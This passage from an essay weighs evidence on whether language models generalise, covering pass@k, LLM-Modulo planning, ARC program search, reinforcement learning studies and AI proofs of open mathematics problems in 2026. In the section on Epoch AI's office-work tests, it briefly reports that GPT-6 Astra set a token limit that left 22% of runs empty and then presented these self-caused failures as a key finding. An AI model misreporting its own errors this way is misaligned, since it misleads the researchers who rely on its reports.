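where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With one correct answer out of ten, the estimate for five attempts is 1 − 126/252, or 50%.

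Putting a model's average accuracy into the first formula gives the wrong result, because problems differ in difficulty. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) used repeated sampling on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of them with one attempt per problem and 56% with 250. If its chance had been 15.9% on every problem, 250 attempts would have solved nearly all of them, so it must have had almost no chance on many of the problems it failed to solve.

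Pass@k also depends on someone being able to recognise the correct answer. Brown and colleagues point out that extra correct attempts directly improve performance where a program can check the answers, as in coding and formal proofs. The check has to be strict, because if one answer in 1,000 is right and the check also passes one in 1,000 wrong answers, about half of the accepted answers will be wrong, however many the model produces.

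Guessing can also give a high pass@k. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) used a set of probability problems with only 30 distinct answers. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 100% with 8,192 attempts. A program choosing at random from those 30 answers would solve each problem within 100 attempts about 97% of the time.

### Generating plans for a checker

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) doubt that language models can plan, but they propose using them as one part of a planning system. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, they describe a loop in which the model proposes a plan and a set of critics tests it. If a critic finds a fault, the model tries again. The feedback may be only "no, try again", or it may list every error, and some critics suggest parts of a better plan.

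Any plan this system returns is correct because a reliable critic has checked it, so the correctness of its plans is not evidence about the model. But the system can find a solution only if the model proposes one, so the share of problems it solves does depend on the model.

With up to 15 rounds of feedback, the system solved 82% of ordinary Blocksworld problems and 70% of problems in Logistics, a package-delivery domain. It solved only about 10% of problems in Mystery Blocksworld, which uses misleading words. The checker did the same job in both versions of Blocksworld, so the gap came from the model's proposals. A designer can use this comparison to test generalisation even when the system contains a perfect checker.

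The 82% is also lower than independent attempts would give. GPT-4 solved about 34% of Blocksworld problems in one attempt. If it had that chance on every problem and every attempt, it would solve 99.8% of them within 15 attempts. Either some problems must have been much harder for the model than others, or it kept repeating mistakes despite the feedback.

The checker has to be external for this to work. When Kambhampati's group had GPT-4 criticise its own solutions to graph-colouring problems, it did worse than with no criticism, because it rejected correct colourings it had found.

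A test designer should therefore report how much the feedback reveals about the solution. A yes-or-no verdict supplies at most one bit, so 15 verdicts supply at most 15 bits. A critic that suggests parts of a plan may supply much of the solution.

### Thousands of programs for each ARC puzzle

Soon after the ARC Prize opened in June 2024, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt combined GPT-4o with a checker to solve ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024) describes how GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 Python programs for each puzzle. The system ran each program on the puzzle's example grids, then had GPT-4o make about 3,000 attempts to repair the 12 most promising ones. It chose which answers to submit by majority vote among the programs that got every example right.

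The system solved 50% of 100 public evaluation puzzles. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that it scored 43% on the semi-private set, while GPT-4o scored 5% when it had to give the answer directly. The version used on the semi-private set generated 2,048 programs per puzzle, according to ARC Prize's discussion of OpenAI's o1. That version scored no higher on the public evaluation set (42%), so there is no sign that it depended on having seen the public puzzles.

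Greenblatt spent about six days on the system, mostly on prompts and ways of representing the grids as text, because GPT-4o was poor at reading them as images. The results on the public puzzles show how much each part added:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| First prompt, 1,024 programs | 25% |
| Best prompt, 1,024 programs | 30% |
| Best prompt, 2,048 programs | 34% |
| Four prompts, 5,120 programs | 37% |
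| The same, with about 3,000 repairs | 50% |

Each doubling of the number of programs added about three points, so we can measure the other improvements by how many fewer programs they required. Greenblatt estimates that reaching 37% would take about 4,000 programs with the best prompt and about 43,000 with the first, so better prompting reduced the number needed roughly tenfold. Reaching 50% without repairs would have taken about 100,000.

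Greenblatt argues that the result contradicts Chollet's claim that language models learn nothing while answering. Anyone defending that claim must either deny that ARC requires some learning on each puzzle or say that the learning consists of choosing among several thousand programs.

The second option is hard to defend. Choosing one program from 8,000 adds at most 13 bits of information. If a correct program involves 50 choices with ten options each, specifying it takes about 166 bits, and a random program would be right once in 10^50 tries. On that assumption, GPT-4o's proposals must already have been very close to the solution. Whether the model worked out something new or recognised a common kind of puzzle is still unclear, and depends on how unusual the puzzles are.

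### The model or the whole system

Chollet interpreted the result differently. A commenter on Greenblatt's post quotes Chollet as calling the method "discrete program search" and saying that a language model with a code interpreter is *neurosymbolic*, meaning it combines a neural network with explicit symbols and rules. In Chollet's view, the model provides intuition about where to look and the search does the rest. Chollet had recommended such a combination for ARC in a 2020 talk, so its success hardly refuted his views on method.

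Greenblatt replied that if any use of Python makes a system neurosymbolic, the claim that neurosymbolic methods are necessary is not very interesting. People also write worse software without an interpreter, and nobody concludes that they lack intelligence. Another commenter objected that the claim still has content, because a language model that returned correct grids directly would refute it. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 with no outside program to test its answers, so this more precise version of the claim was soon refuted.

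Greenblatt is right that the whole system matters if we want to know what AI can do. But to show that the *model* generalises, we need a comparison in which only the model changes. The simplest is to replace it with a weaker source of candidate answers and keep the checker, prompts and number of attempts the same.

ARC offers a rough comparison of this kind. Chollet and colleagues report that a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations, with no language model, scored 40% on the private set. A combination of all the entries to the 2020 competition would have scored 49%. So a score in the forties did not require a language model. However, those programs had knowledge of the task built in, because people had written their operations specifically for ARC. GPT-4o wrote ordinary Python, although its prompts were also specific to ARC.

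The computing budgets were probably unequal as well. The leaderboard that Greenblatt entered allowed about 1,000 times as much computing as the main competition, although Chollet and colleagues describe the budgets as comparable. They conclude that a score applies to an approach at a particular budget, and estimate that an approach like Greenblatt's could reach 85% with about 100 million programs per puzzle.

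A large budget of attempts can hide a real difference between proposers. Suppose a strong model writes a correct program once in 1,000 attempts and a weak one once in 100,000. With 8,000 attempts, the strong model succeeds almost every time and the weak one about 8% of the time. With a million attempts, both almost always succeed. A designer should report results at several budgets, along with how many times more attempts the weaker proposer needs for the same score, which is 100 in this example.

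### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, but some researchers think it only makes the model more likely to give answers it could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing models' pass@k before and after reinforcement learning in which a program checked the answers. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the *base models* overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

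Yue and colleagues gave three further reasons for thinking that training had added nothing new:

- On the 2024 AIME competition, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.
- The trained model's responses were highly probable under the base model. This check covered only two problems, with 16 responses from each model.
- Lucky guesses did not explain the base model's successes. Of 25 hard GSM8K problems that it solved only rarely, at least one response had correct reasoning in 24 cases. The results were also similar on coding problems, where guessing is nearly impossible.

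By contrast, fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's worked solutions raised its pass@k at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that such fine-tuning can add new ways of reasoning, whereas current reinforcement learning only makes a model more efficient at finding existing ones.

Dragoi and colleagues object that pass@k with many attempts rewards rare successes, which may be luck. They instead count the problems that a model solves in at least a given share of its attempts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five kinds of mathematics problem and tested it on out-of-distribution versions of each:

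| Model | Average accuracy | Solved in at least 20% of attempts | Solved in at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO, a common training method | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| KL-Cov, a method that preserves variety | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

The untrained model could reliably solve almost none of these problems, while the best trained one could solve nearly a quarter. This is an OOD improvement in what the model usually does, but it doesn't tell us whether the untrained model could ever have solved the same problems.

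Other studies have found problems that seem to become solvable only through training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) took problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that some became solvable during training, while other problems stopped being solvable. But failing 256 times doesn't prove that the base model can't solve a problem. A model with a 0.1% chance per attempt fails that often 77% of the time, and would solve 23% of such problems if it tried another 256 times. The base model therefore needs a second set of attempts as a control. Training only on problems that the base model had failed in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, which is stronger evidence.

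The distinction between adding and surfacing abilities is also less clear on long problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes existing steps more reliable, which lets models complete long chains of them. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, a 40-step solution succeeds about once in 7,500 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about once in eight. The model can then solve problems it would almost never have solved before, even though none of the steps is new.

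The evidence that the base model overtakes the trained model at larger k is weaker than it looked. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) points out that researchers calculate the whole pass@k curve from the same responses, so separate error bars at each point can't establish that two curves cross. Yang requires significant evidence both that the trained model is ahead at some smaller k and that it is behind at some larger k. Of nine published models tested under common token limits, only one met this standard, and only narrowly. None met it after a correction for testing nine models.

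The token limit alone could decide the result. For one model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, Yang found no crossing with a limit of 8,000 tokens per response, an uncertain one with 16,000 and a clear one with 32,000. The lowest limit cut short 31% of the base model's responses, compared with 12% of the trained model's, which made the base model look worse than it was.

With 32,000 tokens and 1,060 new competition problems, two small trained models fell behind their base model, but two larger ones showed no significant loss. Yang traced the losses to the 2% to 3% of problems on which training had led the model to repeat one wrong answer. In the clearest example, the base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of these problems in 105 of its attempts and the other in none.

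Two other papers from 2026 find that the effect varies from problem to problem. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* argues that the losses fall mainly on problems the base model rarely solves, because training may settle on a wrong approach before the model finds the right one. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* reports that training mostly improves easy problems. Learning hard ones can extend what a model can solve, but it also makes the model forget some easier problems. On out-of-distribution tasks, where there is little forgetting, pass@k can rise.

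Yue and colleagues' evidence therefore supports the view that reinforcement learning mostly makes rare successes common. Their stronger conclusion, that the base model is an upper bound, is poorly supported. Most of these studies used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so they are weak evidence of how much reinforcement learning added to the largest commercial models.

The designer of a generalisation test should decide beforehand how reliable an ability must be. A rise in success rate from 0.1% to 50% on unfamiliar problems is enough to show that a model can solve new problems in practice. To test whether training created the ability, the designer should give the base model the same token limit and enough attempts to reveal a small chance of success, and check for lucky guesses.

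### Testing combined methods

Combined methods are harder to judge, because two methods may do the same job or may work only together. Wang and Zhou also tried their decoding method with a general instruction to reason step by step. Their GSM8K results show both possibilities:

| | Mistral 7B | PaLM-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 9.9% | 34.8% |
| Changed decoding | 25.1% | 63.2% |
| Instruction | 17.5% | 75.1% |
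| Both | 40.2% | 78.6% |

For PaLM-2, the two methods added 28 and 40 points separately but only 44 together. Both get the model to write out its working, so each added less when the other was already in use. For Mistral, they added 15 and 8 points separately and 30 together.

Statisticians call it an *interaction* when the effect of one method depends on another. Whether an interaction appears can depend on the scale used. Adding Mistral's separate gains on the logit scale predicts a combined score of 39%, almost exactly its actual score, so the apparent interaction disappears. The designer should choose the scale before seeing the results.

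With three methods, a *factorial experiment* tests every combination. In this invented example, the test has 400 planning problems with unfamiliar rules. The scaffold is a notepad for recording the position after each move, and the verifier is a simulator that checks plans. The model writes 16 plans for each problem in every condition, so extra attempts alone can't explain the verifier's effect. The system submits the first valid plan when it has the verifier, and otherwise the model chooses one of the 16.

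The last four columns show four possible sets of results, in per cent:

| Model | Scaffold | Verifier | Size matters most | Scaffold matters most | Verifier matters most | Methods work together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | No | No | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Small | Yes | No | 12 | 70 | 12 | 14 |
| Small | No | Yes | 12 | 12 | 74 | 16 |
| Small | Yes | Yes | 14 | 72 | 76 | 20 |
| Large | No | No | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
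| Large | Yes | No | 62 | 74 | 22 | 34 |
| Large | No | Yes | 62 | 22 | 78 | 36 |
| Large | Yes | Yes | 64 | 76 | 80 | 70 |

The *main effect* of a method is the average score with it minus the average score without it:

| Main effect | Size matters most | Scaffold matters most | Verifier matters most | Methods work together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | +50 | +7 | +7 | +25 |
| Scaffold | +2 | +57 | +2 | +14 |
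| Verifier | +2 | +2 | +61 | +16 |

If model size contributes most to the result, the proponent can claim that scaling helped. The designer still has to check whether the larger model's training data contained similar problems.

If the scaffold matters most, both models do well with it and badly without it. The small model may have had an ability that it could not use without a notepad, or the scaffold may contain part of the solution. Reading the scaffold and trying it on unrelated tasks can help distinguish these explanations. The result does not support the claim that the larger model generalises better.

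If the verifier matters most, the designer should add a program that proposes random legal moves, with the same simulator and 16 attempts. If this program also scores about 75%, the problems were easy enough for random search and provide no evidence about either model. If it scores near zero, both models were producing good plans but could not identify the correct ones.

In the last set of results, the scaffold and verifier interact, which the main effects alone would not show. For the small model, the scaffold adds 4 points, the verifier adds 6, and both together add 10. For the large model, they add 14 and 16 points separately but 50 together, which is 20 more than the sum. The interaction remains on the logit scale, where the separate gains predict a score of about 54% for the large model, compared with its actual score of 70%.

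These results would best support the proponent who says that combining modifications can overcome a failure. The scaffold and verifier barely help the small model, so they can't contain the whole solution, and the large model must be contributing something that they make usable. But the claim would be about the combined system. Without help, the large model still fails on 80% of the problems, so a sceptic who had said only that the model can't solve them alone would not have lost.

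Measuring an interaction takes more test items than measuring a main effect. If the eight scores were independent, the extra gain of 20 points would have a standard error of about 6 points with 400 problems, and a 95% interval from about 9 to 31. With 100 problems, the interval would run from about −3 to 43. That includes zero, so the designer could not tell whether combining the methods had produced any extra gain.

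## Whether solving open problems counts as evidence

An unsolved problem has no published solution for a model to memorise. In 2026 AI systems solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, and these results look like the strongest evidence yet that language models generalise. But a new answer can come from old methods, so it helps to check separately whether each result's answer was new, whether its techniques were new, and whether anyone had already combined them.

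### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős's best arrangement was a square grid. The squared distance between two grid points is a sum of two squares, and some numbers are such sums in several ways. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so every point far from the edge has 16 others at a distance of √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these into unit distances. With better choices than 65, the number of pairs grows like

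n^(1 + C/log log n)

for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. OpenAI (2026) reports that the model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for a fixed δ. The mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014.

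Nine mathematicians, including Sawin, simplified the proof and commented on it. As Alon, Bloom and colleagues explain in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Erdős's grid corresponds to a simple number system, the Gaussian integers. Erdős kept this system and used more and more primes. The model instead kept the primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems. The theory showing that suitable systems exist dates from the 1960s, and other mathematicians had already used it to build codes and sphere packings. The answer was new, but it came from applying existing tools to a problem where nobody had used them before. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new".

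Thomas Bloom, one of the nine, thinks people missed the construction because finding it required an unlikely combination of circumstances. A good mathematician had to spend a long time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, expect other number systems to help, and know the relevant theory. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited size. He had thought of increasing the size, but it seemed daunting and such attempts often fail. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the group could have found a counterexample in about the time they spent studying the model's proof, if someone had asked them to look for one. If Wood is right, the solution was closer to existing knowledge than 80 years of failure suggest.

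W. T. Gowers proposes a way to measure this closeness. Suppose the shortest hints that would let an expert find a proof take *k* bits, and the expert then needs time *t* to complete it. The difficulty of the proof is roughly

2^k + t

because an expert without the hints could try every possible sequence of k bits. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the best known construction, and to try number systems of increasing size. Gowers thinks such general advice takes few bits, so a system that can try many approaches might find the proof without it. His measure resembles Chollet's generalisation difficulty, with an expert's knowledge taking the place of the training solution. Gowers guesses that an earlier human proof about a related problem, by Larry Guth and Nets Katz, would have needed much longer hints.

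### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes several inputs and uses polynomials to calculate the same number of outputs. Its Jacobian determinant describes how the map stretches space near each point. If the determinant is not zero at a point, the map can be reversed near that point. The Jacobian conjecture held that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, a single polynomial map reverses the original everywhere.

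In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample with three variables, found using the model Claude Fable. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes it out in three lines. The determinant is always −2, yet the map sends three different points to the same place:

- (0, 0, −1/4)
- (1, −3/2, 13/2)
- (−1, 3/2, 13/2)

All three go to (−1/4, 0, 0), so no map can reverse it. Anyone can check this with a short calculation.

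Finding the map is much harder. Its polynomials have degree up to seven, so the determinant could have degree 18, with 1,329 coefficients that must all be zero. (Tao's post gives 1,299, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) Three polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust. Tao concludes that brute force would be very unlikely to find such a map. His conclusion applies to a search through arbitrary polynomials. Searching only maps with a special structure would be far easier.

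Tao also explains the counterexample by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. The cubic (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) splits into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, because any of the three brackets can be the linear one. Three inputs therefore give the same output. But a small change to the factors can't swap their roots, so the multiplication is reversible nearby once the scale of the factors is fixed. Surprisingly, part of this construction is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, and Tao has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for that.

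This explanation uses familiar algebra, but mathematicians worked it out afterwards, so it doesn't show how Fable found the map. Fable also had help in choosing what to work on. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, note that Alpöge's announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question.

### The October release

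On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI counts 63% of these problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026, *On mass-produced math*). Complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, accompany 42% of the results. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others.

One of the computer-checked results concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function all have real part 1/2. Before October, nobody had proved that their real parts stay below any fixed number less than 1. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that no one had imagined proving this without proving the full hypothesis. Alpöge proved the full hypothesis with Claude in November.

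The three results differ in what was new:

| Result | Answer | Technique | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | New, and contrary to what most experts believed | Known in number theory | New to this problem |
| Jacobian conjecture | New | Familiar algebra in Tao's explanation, but the model's own method is unclear | New |
| Zeros of the zeta function | New | Includes a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers such as primes | Makes two existing methods of comparison work together |

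### The case for generalisation

Proponents can argue that the training data lacked the answer to the unit distance problem and suggested the wrong one. A model that only repeated the experts' opinion would have tried to prove the conjecture. Arul Shankar, who read the model's reasoning, found that it spent most of its effort trying to build a counterexample. He concludes that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Gowers would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation.

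The proofs are also long, and one wrong step can ruin them. In 2025, reasoning models typically made a mistake about 40 moves into the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi. The proof about the zeta function is 199 pages long, and a computer has checked it.

According to OpenAI, the model that solved the unit distance problem was general-purpose and had no scaffold for searching through proof strategies. The October results cover most broad areas of mathematics, and only 21% of them are counterexamples, so lucky searches for unusual examples can't explain the rest. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. On average, each used about three hours of the computing that ChatGPT Pro offers subscribers, although the result about the zeta function did not come from this standard procedure.

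Solving an open problem can count as evidence even if the model only combined known techniques, because tests such as SCAN treat new combinations of familiar parts as out-of-distribution. Much human mathematics also consists of such combinations. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the "clever new ideas" in the October papers would use them to do new things.

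This case refutes the claim that language models can only reproduce solutions they have seen. It doesn't show how far they can go beyond known techniques, or whether they do as well in other fields.

### Undisclosed methods and failures

In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), written the day after the October release, Marcus complains that OpenAI had not disclosed its procedure or the model's architecture, training data or failure rate. He writes that the system might be a step towards AGI or a clever use of Lean and synthetic data with "no generality whatsoever".

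The failure rate is now partly known. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved about 6% of them and made some progress on another 3%. Leech and colleagues compare this with the 45% success rate that OpenAI announced earlier. A success rate depends heavily on which problems were chosen, so it has little meaning without a list of them.

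The successes still count as evidence if the success rate is low, because experts had solved none of these problems. The failures matter for judging what kind of ability the model has. If it solved the problems that needed only short hints and failed on those that needed new theory, that would support the sceptics' view that it stays close to its training data. Experts could test this by estimating the hints needed for a random sample of the October proofs. Comparing them with the failures is harder, since nobody knows what the missing proofs would require.

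Some earlier announcements gave no failure rate. In August OpenAI published solutions to ten problems and said it had spent less than $2,000 on each. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

Secrecy about training data is harder to overcome. Searching the published literature can show whether people knew a technique, but not whether the model learned it from synthetic data. If a company trained a model heavily on computer-checked proofs written by other models, a technique could be common in the training data without appearing in any journal. OpenAI has published its prompts for only ten of the October results, and the summaries of the model's attempts cover the same ten.

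After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* that Alpöge had guided Claude for months and had relied on Lean and its library of over two million lines of mathematics. He also compared the result to Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997, which led to little outside chess. The point about guidance is fair for that proof, but it doesn't apply to results that came from a single prompt. The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and answers questions about almost anything.

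### Coverage and exact checking

The ARC Prize Foundation offers a more specific explanation. It holds that reasoning models can automate fields where they have enough knowledge and get exact feedback. Mathematics meets both conditions. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation accepts that models can make discoveries in such fields, and cites a new result in quantum physics. Solutions to open mathematical problems therefore don't contradict its view.

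The paper also states that human reasoning, unlike a model's, is not bound by knowledge of a field. The unit distance problem is a poor example of this difference. Daniel Litt, another of the nine commentators, suggests that such problems may stay open because they need ideas from areas that most people working on them don't know.

"Enough knowledge" is also a flexible condition, since after any success one can say the model must have known enough. The requirement for exact checking is easier to test, because it predicts that models will do worse, even in familiar kinds of work, where only human judgement can tell good work from bad.

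Epoch AI's tests of its own office work fit this prediction. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the organisation gave models tasks such as planning research and designing graphics, then graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. If a model met every item on a task's marking scheme, Epoch AI could hand over that task. In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

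The November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), had similar results, with none of six models meeting the employee standard. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. The unit distance proof also reused existing ideas, but a proof either works or fails. A research plan built from old ideas can look acceptable without being any good, so the model gets no clear signal to try something else.

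The study does not cleanly test the Foundation's explanation, because open-ended tasks may simply be harder. Epoch AI also removed a chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it, so the remaining tasks understate what models can do. Models also continue to improve on tasks that lack exact checking. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's 65%, although the two were about equal on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks.

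In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on an index of mathematical ability, but 164 for software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Programs can check much of the work in software engineering too, so exact checking is not the only thing that matters. Skill in mathematics evidently doesn't carry over fully to other fields, so each field needs its own test.

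### A theorem and a puzzle game

Oddly, as OpenAI itself noticed, GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem about networks, but scored only 7.8% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, which many people can play. The conjecture says that in any network where cutting a single link never separates two connected points, one can choose closed loops that together use every link exactly twice.

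This contrast seems to fit the Foundation's view, since the literature on networks is vast and the games are new. The standard harness also caused much of the failure by deleting the model's reasoning, but it explains only part of the contrast. Even with its memory restored, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about ten points below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, who certainly could not have proved the conjecture.

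The comparison was also uneven because it set one success, which OpenAI chose to mention because it was impressive, against an average of 7.8% over all the games. A fair comparison would replace the single proof with the share of open problems that the same model solved from a fixed list.

OpenAI gives another example that weakens the contrast. GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. The game is a sequel, so the model may have learned much of what it needed from the original.

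By September the contrast had disappeared. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. The earlier low score on the games therefore did not reflect a lasting limit. But the games also show a player exactly when a level is complete, so Astra's success on them does not settle the question of exact checking.

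### A fairer test

Several efforts in 2026 have met some of the conditions for a better test. In February, the First Proof challenge set ten research problems whose authors had solved them but not published the answers. The rules forbade people to contribute mathematical ideas. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten, and The Stack reports that five may have been correct. However, OpenAI's researchers had prompted the model during its attempts without keeping clear records. When the organisers tested public models, the models produced confident proofs of all ten problems, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable. A test should therefore count false claims of success as well as correct proofs.

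Ten problems are also too few. If a model solves five, its true success rate on problems of that kind could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems comes closer to a complete record. *FrontierMath* describes a pilot set of 14 problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, each rated for importance. As of July, according to *About FrontierMath* (2026), Epoch AI ran each model four times per problem, with a limit of a million output tokens per run. It named the tools the models could use and counted a solution in the main results only after a mathematician had confirmed it. But a model that could solve 6% of such problems would still have a 42% chance of solving none of the 14. The set also includes only problems whose solutions a program can check, so it can't test the objection about exact checking.

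A fairer test would keep these rules but use more problems, such as 100 from mathematics and 100 from fields without automatic checking. Specialists in those fields could supply questions whose answers they have not yet published, as First Proof did. For example, archaeologists might ask for a translation of a newly found inscription, and biologists for an explanation of an unexpected result. Judges would grade the model's answers alongside those of human specialists, without knowing which were which.

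The organisers should give a judge the list of problems before any attempts, and publish every attempt afterwards with its cost. This would prevent a company from trying 4,000 problems and announcing only the ten it solved. The organisers should also record any help from people.

For each success, experts from every field the solution draws on should search the earlier literature. Wood points out that the model's original unit distance paper left out closely related work, so its references are a poor guide to what was new. The experts should report separately on whether the answer, the technique and the combination were new, and estimate what hints a specialist would have needed to find the solution.

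The two halves need to be about equally hard. The organisers could match them by how long specialists took to answer the questions, but then all the mathematical problems would also need to be already solved and unpublished. If a model solved 30% of the mathematical problems and 28% of the others, it would be hard to argue that its success depends on exact checking. If it solved 30% and 5%, the result would support the Foundation's view, though the solved mathematical problems would still count as evidence of generalisation within mathematics.
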